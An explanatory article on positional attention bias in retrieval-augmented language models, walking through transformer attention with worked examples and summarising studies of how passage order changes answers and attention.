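# Positional attention bias: why language models answer from the first or last retrieved passage

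## How a model reads several passages, and where their order can enter

Language models often answer a question using several texts that a search system has found. Many models tend to answer from whichever text comes first or last, even though reordering the texts doesn't change the information in them. One explanation is positional attention bias, which means that when a model combines information from its prompt, part of the weight it gives to a text depends on the text's position rather than its content.

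In an invented example, a prompt consists of five short passages followed by the question "Who designed the Tarn Bridge?" Passage 1 is about Ines Calder, an engineer who repaired the bridge in 1931. Passage 2 is about Tomas Reve, who built the railway viaduct beside the bridge. Passage 3 says that Ada Lindqvist drew the plans for the bridge. Passage 4 is about Hugo Brandt, the mayor who paid for the bridge, and passage 5 is about Pia Moreau, who designed a footbridge downstream. The right answer is Lindqvist, but the model answers "Ines Calder". If someone moves passage 3 to the front and changes nothing else, the same model may well answer correctly.

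Passage 3 is the gold passage, the one that contains the correct answer, and the other four are distractors. (Many papers say "document" instead of "passage".) The example follows a test in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a question and a set of Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The distractors were the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. Distractors like these offer plausible wrong answers, such as Calder, an engineer who did work on the bridge.

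Fetching texts and giving them to a model along with the question goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, which comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained their system with the best five or ten chunks for each question. Passage order could not have misled that system. It read the question with one passage at a time, and in the simpler of its two versions it added up the results:

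P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum over the passages is the same in any order. Order becomes a problem when all the passages go into a single prompt, one after another. Liu and colleagues designed their test to mimic this arrangement, which they say underlies many commercial search and question-answering products.

### From text to hidden states

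A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "talked" may become "talk" and "ed" (MIT course notes, *Transformers*). The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. Models usually have 12 to 96 layers, or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and each number in it is called a channel.

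In the early layers, the hidden state of "Calder" represents little beyond the name. In later layers, it can also represent that this Calder is an engineer and that she repaired something. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the prompt's final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Whether the answer begins with "Ines" or "Ada" therefore depends on what information has reached the prompt's final token.

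Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, with the same weights at every position. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any effect of passage order on the answer must come through attention.

### One attention head

Attention resembles a dictionary lookup that accepts partial matches. In the MIT notes' example, the entries are foods and the search term is "mexican". No entry has that name, but the lookup returns a blend of all the entries, with closer matches weighted more heavily.

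An attention head performs this look-up inside the model. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices, whose numbers come from training, and so obtains three vectors. The query represents what the current token is looking for, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the information that the token passes on. For token i and a token j that does not come after it, with d as the length of the query:

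score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), summing over all m ≤ i

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × vⱼ, summing over all j ≤ i

The dot in the top line means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large number when query and key point the same way. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced this design as the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, divide by √d because vectors with many entries give very large dot products. They suspected that such large values leave training with hardly any signal to learn from. The middle line is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and scales the results to add up to 1, giving the attention weights. Passage 1 can therefore gain attention only if something else loses it.

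Consider an example with three tokens: "Calder", "Lindqvist" and the final token of the prompt. Queries and keys are single numbers, so d is 1. The final token's query is 2, and the three tokens' keys are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the scores are 1, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the value of "Calder" is (1, 0), that of "Lindqvist" is (0, 1) and that of the final token is (0, 0), the head's output is (0.24, 0.67), which comes mostly from the value of "Lindqvist".

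Suppose the first position in the prompt adds a bonus of 1.5 to the score of whatever token is there. The scores become 2.5, 2 and 0 and the weights 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, so the output is mostly "Calder". If the two names are swapped, "Lindqvist" gets the bonus, and the weights are 0.90 for "Lindqvist", 0.07 for "Calder" and 0.03 for the final token. Without the bonus, "Lindqvist" scores one point higher than "Calder" in either order. The bonus is made up, but researchers who study positional attention bias investigate whether real models contain anything like it and what produces it.

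### Many heads, many layers

The original transformer had eight heads in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could pick up different relations between tokens. A layer does not replace the hidden state with the output of its heads. It adds the output to what was there before, and does the same with the output of the feed-forward network:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

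The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. The residual connection is the path that carries the old x past each part unchanged. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added since. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

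This makes attention weights harder to interpret. By the middle layers, the hidden state of "Lindqvist" in passage 3 may contain information that earlier layers moved there from passages 1 and 2. If so, a large weight on that token partly reflects attention to information from those earlier passages.

### Where order gets in

Without the condition that j may not exceed i, the three formulas for a head do not depend on token order, so shuffling the tokens would not change the final token's sum. Two further devices give the model information about the order of the tokens.

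One is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models of this kind learn by predicting the next token at every point in a text, and the task would be trivial if attention could reach ahead to the answer. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the example without the bonus, and with a query of 1 for "Lindqvist", the full set of weights looks like this:

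| | to "Calder" | to "Lindqvist" | to final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "Calder" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| from "Lindqvist" | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| from final token | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

All three tokens draw on "Calder", but only the final token draws on the final token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a network that links every token to every other, with the mask limiting each link to one direction. In the bridge prompt, the model computes the hidden states of passage 1 without access to the other passages, and those of passage 5 with access to all four before it. No passage has access to the question, because the question comes last. Reordering the passages therefore changes their hidden states. An early token also has more ways to affect the end of the prompt because it acts on later tokens both directly and through the tokens in between, as Wu,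 Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*.

The other device is the positional encoding, which supplies attention with each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector, built from sines and cosines of the token's position number, to each token's starting vector. Newer methods act inside the attention computation. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Position information is useful because word order carries meaning. For example, "Calder succeeded Lindqvist" and "Lindqvist succeeded Calder" contain the same words but mean different things. But the same encoding also registers that passage 1 comes before passage 3, which has no bearing on who designed the bridge.

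Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that order can enter in no other way. Feed-forward networks, layer normalisation and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values all process a given hidden state identically at every position. The argument follows from the design, without experiment, but it establishes only where order can enter. Which place a model favours, and how strongly, also depends on the values the matrices acquire in training. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) draws a related distinction between positional encodings, which concern how attention represents order, and position bias, which concerns how the architecture processes it. A model could represent the order of the five passages perfectly and still have no preference among them.

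### Three claims that need separate evidence

Attention weights belong to single tokens, so talk of attention to a passage needs a definition. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, take the weights that a passage's tokens receive when the model predicts the next token, and average them over the tokens of the passage and over all layers and heads. They then treat the result as depending on two things:

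attention to passage x in place k = f(relevance of x, bias of place k)

where f rises with both. Positional attention bias is the part that comes from k. When it favours places near the start of the prompt, the model shows primacy, and when it favours places near the end, recency. A model can show both, and then the middle loses. Researchers also use the two words for accuracy, as Liu and colleagues do when they report that models use information best at the beginning or end of a prompt. This double use makes it easy to run together three different claims.

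The accuracy claim is that a model's success depends on the position of the gold passage. Testing it means moving the Lindqvist passage to different positions and counting correct answers, without looking inside the model. The attention claim is that the attention weight a passage receives depends on its position. Testing that requires access to the model's internals and a comparison of the same passage in different positions. The causal claim is that the uneven attention produces the uneven accuracy, so a model whose attention did not depend on position would answer correctly as often with the Lindqvist passage in the middle as with it at the front.

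Even if the accuracy claim and the attention claim are both true of a model, the causal claim may be false. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that looking only at the weights ignores the size of those vectors. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06 to the output, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.2. Averaging over all heads can also hide the few that carry the answer. Something else could also cause both the accuracy pattern and the attention pattern. Hsieh and colleagues note that attention weights correlate with what a model writes but don't necessarily cause it, and from the correlation they only conjecture that positional bias explains the errors. Testing the causal claim requires changing the attention and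 checking whether the answer changes with it.

The positional part of attention has five main candidate sources. Positional encodings may lower the scores of distant tokens and so favour the passages closest to the question. The causal mask may favour the first passages, because their tokens have the most routes to the end of the prompt, and residual connections change how that advantage builds up across layers. Attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, are usually at the start of the prompt. Some hidden-state channels rise or fall steadily with position, so queries and keys computed from the hidden state can encode a token's position. Training may also lead the model to favour certain positions, for instance if instructions in the training data mostly come first.

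These candidates overlap, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. If Wang and colleagues are right that position information enters only through the mask or the encoding, then sinks and positional channels must get it from one of those two, and training works on whatever they supply.

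## How passage order changes the answer

In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the passage containing the answer moved from the best position to the worst. In a similar test from October 2026, GPT-5.2 lost about two points. But the later test was also easier, and order still changes many answers when passages contradict each other.

### The test from 2023

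Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had asked Google. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages. They sorted the distractors from most to least relevant and inserted the gold passage at a chosen position. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

For comparison, they also tested each model with no passages, so that it had to answer from memory, and with only the gold passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% from memory and 88.3% with the gold passage. Claude-1.3 scored 48.3% and 76.1%, and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct scored 31.5% and 81.9%. When they added distractors, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the gold passage came first or last and low when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages and the gold one in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than it had from memory. This may be partly because the prompt told the model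 to use the search results. A model that misses the gold passage and follows this instruction won't answer from memory.

The curve also appeared when the distractors were in random order and the prompt included a note about this, and when they were random Wikipedia passages instead of search results. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models on a subset of 500 questions but showed the same curve. Among the Llama 2 models, those with 13 and 70 billion parameters did well with the gold passage at either end, while the 7-billion-parameter model favoured only the end of the prompt.

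An AI agent later repeated the 20-passage test on GPT-3.5-Turbo for *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings. The agent ran 200 questions at each of the 20 positions and counted only exact matches with an accepted answer. The model scored 53.4% when the gold passage was among the first five, 42.7% when it was in positions 9 to 13, and 45.1% when it was among the last five. The early advantage was statistically significant, but the small recovery at the end was not. Averaging over five positions may hide a rise limited to the very last one.

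Liu and colleagues also tested key-value retrieval, a task without plausible wrong answers. The prompt lists 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asks for the value that belongs to one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. The worst score was 45.6% when the key appeared only after the list. Stating the key before the list as well brought every model close to 100%. The same change barely affected how accuracy varied with passage position in the question-answering task. Stating the key first lets the model use it while processing each pair. That seems to be enough for exact string matching, but not when the model also has to choose among passages that all look relevant.

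### Shorter prompts

Many search systems give the language model fewer than 20 passages. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) placed the gold passage in every position of prompts with 5 and 10 passages. They compared random distractors with related ones that a keyword search had found for the question but that lacked the answer. They tested TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and three larger open models.

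The larger models handled random distractors well wherever the gold passage stood. Related distractors made position matter much more, and the models disagreed about which end was better. These are the results for five passages and questions from the same Google collection:

| Model | Better position for the gold passage | Gap between first and last, random distractors | Gap between first and last, related distractors |
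|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | first | 1.16% | 12.45% |
| Solar 10.7B | first | 1.34% | 2.72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | last | 1.95% | 6.81% |

On a second set of questions, HotpotQA, Llama 2 did better with the gold passage in positions 2, 3 and 4 of five than at either end, the reverse of the "lost in the middle" effect. TinyLlama favoured the first position in nearly every condition, even when the distractors were random. Moving the gold passage made less difference with ten passages than with five, so a longer prompt does not always mean a stronger bias.

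Hutter and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B favoured the start of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that it favoured the end. The two tests differed in their instructions, distractors and length. One used twenty passages, which nearly filled Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, and the other used five, which took up far less of it.

### Nearly full prompts

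A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured prompt length as a share of this window. They tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using prompts that filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt and used unrelated text for the rest.

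Their measure of being lost in the middle adds up the two advantages that the ends have over the middle:

intensity = (accuracy first − accuracy middle) + (accuracy last − accuracy middle)

If accuracy at either end is no higher than in the middle, the intensity counts as zero. Hypothetical accuracies of 90% at the start, 80% in the middle and 95% at the end would give an intensity of 10 + 15 = 25 percentage points.

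On average, the effect was strong while the prompt filled up to half of the window and declined sharply beyond that. Beyond that point, accuracy held up for text at the end of the prompt but dropped for text at the beginning, sometimes below the level of the middle. When the prompt filled the window, Llama 3 70B did best with the relevant text last, then in the middle, then first. This may explain why some tests with prompts of around 100,000 tokens found no dip in the middle.

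The idea that the pattern depends on how much of the window the prompt fills would also fit the two results for Llama 2 7B, which favoured the end when its window was nearly full and the start when it was not. But the larger Llama 2 models kept their U-shaped curve with the same 20 passages and the same window. Results for GPT-3.5-Turbo also count against the idea. Liu and colleagues tested versions with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows. The 20-passage prompts filled most of the smaller window and about a quarter of the larger one, yet the two accuracy curves were almost identical. The pattern may instead depend on the length of the texts a model was mostly trained on, which can differ from its official window. Veseli and colleagues similarly speculate that the dip in the middle comes from training on short sequences.

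Their experiment also suggests that most of the positional loss occurs when the model looks for the information, before it reasons with it. Each item had two true-or-false questions. One could be answered from a single sentence, such as "Is Julie younger than Julian?" The other required combining two sentences, such as "Is Samantha younger than Julian?" when the text says that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian. When a model got the single-sentence question wrong, it answered the two-sentence question correctly 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, which is no better than guessing. When it got the single-sentence question right, the figure was 72% to 82%, and for some models position then made hardly any difference.

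### Missing the right passage or following a wrong one

In the bridge example, a model that fails to find passage 3 might reply that the passages don't name the designer, or it might guess a name from memory. Answering "Ines Calder" is a different error, because the model has taken the name from passage 1. Liu, Hutter, Veseli and their respective colleagues all count correct answers, so their main results don't distinguish these two kinds of error. In the test by Veseli and colleagues, the filler text contained no competing answer, so the test mostly measures whether a model can find the right one. To learn whether position makes a model more likely to answer from a wrong passage, researchers have to record which passage the answer agrees with, or put a misleading passage in different positions.

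Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, did the latter. They first measured how misleading each distractor is on its own. A model receives a question and one passage, with the instruction to answer from the passage or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

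They called a distractor hard if this number was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. Then they put one hard distractor among weak ones and moved it through ten positions. No passage contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer every time. The probability that Qwen 2.5 7B answered anyway was 36% to 44% when the hard distractor was near the beginning or end, and 28% to 34% when it was in the middle. The favoured positions therefore increase the influence of misleading passages as well as correct ones.

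The same holds when the gold passage is present. With the gold passage first and four weak distractors after it, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8%. Replacing the third passage with a hard distractor lowered the score to 75.1%, and replacing the fifth lowered it to 72.9%. In one case, the question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. Passage 2 gave the right answer, the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City, but the last passage covered only the Summer Games, and the model answered "1996 in Atlanta". When the researchers moved the last passage to position 3 and left passage 2 where it was, the model answered "2002".

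Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, isolated this kind of error with only two passages. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it, and ran every pair in both orders. The question came before the passages, unlike in the bridge prompt. All six open models were more accurate when the correct passage came first, though the difference was not statistically significant for Qwen3.5-9B.

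Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers. Because the two passages support opposite answers, a changed answer means that the model agreed with the first passage both times or with the second passage both times. The accuracies and the share of changed answers are enough to work out how often each happened, as the last two columns show:

| Model | Accuracy, correct passage first | Accuracy, correct passage second | Agrees with the first passage in both orders | Agrees with the second passage in both orders |
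|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 17% | 8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 12% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 7% | 5% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, loses only 2.1 points of accuracy, but this understates how much order affects it. About 7% of its answers match whichever passage comes first and about 5% match whichever comes second, and these effects mostly cancel out in the average. Order can also change answers that a model gives with high confidence. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 1 with the passages in one order and almost 0 in the other.

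*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also finds an advantage for the first passage when passages conflict. Models were less likely to abandon their initial answer if the evidence for it came at the start. But according to *MillStone* (2025), the 2024 study that introduced the ConflictBank dataset found that larger models favoured later pieces of evidence.

### Estimating a weight for each position

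With more than two passages, it is harder to tell how much each position contributes to the answer. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) estimated these contributions for four open models released in 2024 in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked the models questions with two equally acceptable answers. For example, the models had to name an influential philosopher, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. The prompt contained two, three or five short biographies of men or women. In a second set of questions, the options were a liberal and a conservative opinion, and the passages supported one or the other.

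Since neither option is wrong, accuracy plays no part in this test. The researchers instead computed the share of answers that named a woman minus the share that named a man, which gives a number between −1 and 1. They scored the passages in each position in the same way, so that 1 means a woman's biography always stood there. Then they varied the mix in every position, using 243 combinations for five passages, and fitted this equation:

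lean of the answers = w₁ × lean of position 1 + … + wₖ × lean of position k + the model's own lean

Suppose a model has no preference between women and men, and gives a weight of 0.6 to the first passage and 0.2 to the second. If a woman's biography always comes first and a man's second, the answers favor the woman by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the model never refuses to answer, it names the woman 70% of the time and the man 30%.

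On the political questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave the most weight to early passages. Mistral 7B gave weight to both early and late ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B spread it more evenly. On the questions about people, Llama still favoured early passages, but Qwen favoured late ones, and Gemma and Mistral were more balanced. The patterns stayed largely the same on another set of political questions. A model's positional weights therefore seem specific to the kind of task, and it would be risky to assume that they hold in general.

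The equation also assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever the others contain. This worked well for the political questions, where the fitted weights explained 90% to 99% of the variation in combinations not used in the fit. It worked badly for Gemma with five biographies, where the weights explained only 40%. Gemma refused to answer many of those questions, so its weights there are not very reliable. For all four models, the influence of any single position shrank as the number of passages grew.

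### Ordinary search results

If models favour certain positions, putting the best passages there should help. Liu and colleagues proposed moving relevant passages towards the start of the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues tested several such rearrangements on passages from real search systems, with 500 questions from each of three collections. Each prompt could contain one relevant passage, several or none. The better search systems returned more relevant passages but also more hard distractors, which are irrelevant passages likely to mislead the model. Over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results.

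They arranged the top five passages in search order, in reverse order and at random. A fourth arrangement put the highest-ranked passages where the model had used a gold passage best in the earlier test, and a fifth put them where distractors had done the least harm. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy ranged from 68.5% in search order to 71.7% in the fourth arrangement, with random order at 71.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it ranged from 74.3% to 75.5%. None of the arrangements was significantly better than random order.

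Cuconasu and colleagues explain this by cancellation. The passages that a search system ranks highest include both the most useful and the most misleading ones, so a favoured position helps both. This is plausible given their tests with hard distractors, but they did not measure the cancellation directly. Having several relevant passages in one prompt would also reduce the effect, because at least one is likely to be in a good position. There was also little to gain, since moving the gold passage through the five positions had changed Qwen's accuracy by less than four points when all the distractors were weak.

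This is a good reason for someone who runs a search system to improve the search before worrying about passage order. But order can still change many individual answers, some for the better and some for the worse, while average accuracy stays almost the same, as with Qwen3.5-9B.

### The effect in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test in October 2026 on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the gold passage in positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and the worst of the five positions, for models answering without extended reasoning:

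| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the models still did somewhat better with the gold passage at the beginning or end, but the gaps are far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500 and the best of five results is nearly always higher than the worst. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash finds simple facts accurately wherever they appear, even when the prompt nearly fills the context window.

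Better models explain only part of the improvement. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from other questions, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20-point drop came from a test with related distractors. Hutter and colleagues found that Llama 2's gap grew from about 1% to over 12% when related distractors replaced random ones. Random distractors don't fully explain the improvement either, because the models of 2023 showed a U-shaped curve with them too. But the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 show mainly that these models can find a relevant passage among irrelevant ones, not how either would handle 19 passages that all seem to answer the question.

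Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that choosing between rival answers remains the harder problem. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option from A to D. When DeepSeek-V4 had to answer immediately, its accuracy varied by 8.1 points, three times as much as with passages in English. When they asked it to think step by step, the variation fell to 1.5 points. Answer options compete with one another as related passages do, although they are much closer to the end of the prompt.

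DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 also gave more even results across passage positions in thinking mode, where they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of these, the model without thinking had failed to compare passages that contradicted each other, and in 28% it had cited some passages but missed the most relevant one. For the remaining third, the researchers could not tell from the answers why thinking had helped.

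## Whether attention to a passage decides the answer

Counting answers usually doesn't show why a model missed the gold passage, so some researchers have measured how much attention each passage receives. Wrong answers tend to come from passages that receive a lot of attention, and in one experiment, raising the attention to the right text made the model more accurate. It is harder to say how much attention contributes to the drop in accuracy when the gold passage is in the middle of the prompt, partly because the usual measure averages over many heads that do different things.

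### Attention and wrong answers

Hsieh and colleagues measure the attention to a passage by averaging the weights that its tokens receive from the last token of the prompt:

attention to passage k = (1 / Nₖ) × Σⱼ weight(last token, j), summing over the Nₖ tokens of passage k

Each weight in the sum is an average over all heads and layers. Dividing by Nₖ prevents a passage from scoring higher just because it is long. Suppose a model has two heads and a passage has two tokens. If one head gives the tokens weights of 0.02 and 0.04, and the other gives them 0.10 and 0, the attention to the passage is 0.04. Vicuna-7B, the model in this study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the average covers 1,024 heads.

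The prompts contained 20 passages, with the gold passage in position 10 and the question both before and after the passages. The researchers looked only at questions that the model got wrong. Attention followed a U-shape, high for passages near the beginning and end and low in the middle. The U-shape remained when the researchers shuffled the passages, so relevance alone does not explain it, although the distractors were originally in order of relevance. Content also affected attention, since position 10 received clearly more when it held the gold passage than after shuffling, but the model still answered wrongly despite this extra attention.

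To find out where the wrong answers came from, Hsieh and colleagues compared the wording of each response with each passage. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, so "Ines Calder" in the bridge example would match passage 1. They then divided the 20 passages into the ten with the most attention and the ten with the least. In 526 of 712 wrong answers (74%), the most similar passage was in the half with more attention. If attention were unrelated to the source of the answer, that share should be about half.

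This result could also occur if attention doesn't decide the answer. The model might favour the first passage for a reason unrelated to its attention weights, and that passage would still usually be in the more attended half because of the U-shaped attention pattern. A passage may also attract attention and supply the answer for the same reason, such as mentioning an engineer when the question is about a designer. The split into halves is also coarse, since a passage in the upper half may be only the tenth most attended.

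### Doubling the attention to one item

Changing the attention directly is a better test. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this with key-value retrieval. They doubled the attention weights on the 25th pair in a list while the model processed the prompt, and the model retrieved that pair's value more often when the question asked for it. They conclude that uneven attention causes the uneven accuracy "to a large extent".

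The result shows that extra attention to the right item can help, but not that a lack of attention was the original problem, since extra attention could also help if the problem had another cause. The list also contained no plausible wrong answers. A matching test for the bridge prompt would double the attention to passage 3 in one run and to passage 1 in another. If attention decides the answer, "Lindqvist" should become more likely in the first run and "Calder" in the second. Hsieh and colleagues' calibration method, which subtracts an estimate of positional bias, comes closer to this test because it changes the attention to whole passages.

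### How much attention the right text can lose

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) measured both attention and success in 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or made up of similar sentences about other codes, including some that gave a different code for the river.

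Instead of averaging over all heads, Yinuo Liu used eight heads for each model, namely those that attended most to the sentence when nothing surrounded it. In that condition the sentence received between 0.51 and 0.77 of their attention, depending on the model. Similar sentences lowered this to between 0.17 and 0.31. The study compared this share with the drop in the probability of the right code:

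loss = log(probability without surrounding text / probability with it)

The attention left on the sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Attention remained the better predictor among trials with the same length and the sentence at the same depth. A general preference for the first text in the prompt therefore can't explain the link between attention and loss, though it might in the Vicuna study. But a rival code both draws attention and offers a wrong answer, so the link could still be partly indirect. Accuracy was at least 97% in prompts without a rival code for the same key and between 25% and 52% in prompts with one or more. Yinuo Liu did not change the attention and calls the evidence predictive, not causal.

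For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the sentence's share of attention fell to a threshold of about 0.35, below which the loss rose steeply. If passages behave the same way, this threshold could explain why related distractors made position matter so much more in the test by Hutter and colleagues. In an invented example, a gold passage receives 0.60 of the attention at the start of the prompt and 0.45 in the middle. Both shares are above the threshold, so the model answers correctly either way. If a distractor takes away 0.15, the shares fall to 0.45 and 0.30, and the model fails only when the gold passage is in the middle. None of these studies tested this explanation on retrieved passages.

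Other evidence suggests that models can fail even when they can't attend to irrelevant text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which Llama and Mistral could attend only to the evidence and the question. The irrelevant tokens between them were masked but kept their positions. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens.

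Yinuo Liu argues that hiding the tokens itself harms performance, because it creates long gaps between positions that never occur in training. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96% to 99% of trials when the text was visible, but in only 48% to 54% when it was hidden. This objection is strong for simple retrieval but less decisive for tasks that require reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without extra text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with hidden text, and the study has no visible-text comparison for longer prompts.

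### The attention basin

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the U-shape over passages in a range of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and named it the attention basin. Their measure averages over all tokens of the question and answer, whereas Hsieh and colleagues used only the last prompt token. It also differs in adding up the weights within a passage, so longer passages score higher.

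Yi and colleagues then turned 20 passages into one continuous text by deleting all punctuation and labels such as "Document [1]" and putting everything in lower case. The U-shape in attention disappeared. A causal mask or positional encoding that favoured the first passages regardless of content would have favoured them in both versions, so at least the extra attention to the beginning seems to depend on signs that the prompt consists of separate passages. Yi and colleagues infer that models treat the passages as a set and attend to its edges. That is possible, but the test removed labels, punctuation and capitals together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Punctuation can itself draw a lot of attention, so removing it may have changed the pattern.

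Position still mattered after the change, as the models now strongly favoured the end. In a related test on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several passages, the researchers gave the models five passages per question and placed the most relevant one either first or last. The models scored 0.9 percentage points higher when it was last with the boundaries intact, and 2.1 points higher without them.

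To connect attention with accuracy, Yi and colleagues gave ten models two passages they needed and one irrelevant passage, in all six orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the needed passages received the most attention than in those where the irrelevant one did. The difference ranged from 1 point for two of the Qwen 2.5 models to 8 points for InternLM3 8B. But the researchers changed the attention by reordering the passages, which also changes what information each passage's hidden states contain, so attention may not be the only reason for the difference.

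Yi and colleagues also prove, under two assumptions, that more attention to the correct passage makes the correct answer more likely. They assume that the final hidden state is a sum of separate contributions from the passages, weighted by attention, and that the passages' representations do not overlap. The first assumption already includes most of what the proof is meant to establish about the role of attention. They acknowledge that real transformers do not strictly satisfy these assumptions.

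Their method for improving answers, AttnRank, uses the bias instead of removing it. It first measures the average attention to each position, for which about 400 sample prompts are enough. Then it puts the passage that the search system rated most relevant in the position with the most attention, the next in the position with the second most, and so on. The table shows average accuracy for ten models with five passages per question:

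| Order of the passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| AttnRank | 44.72% | 34.72% |

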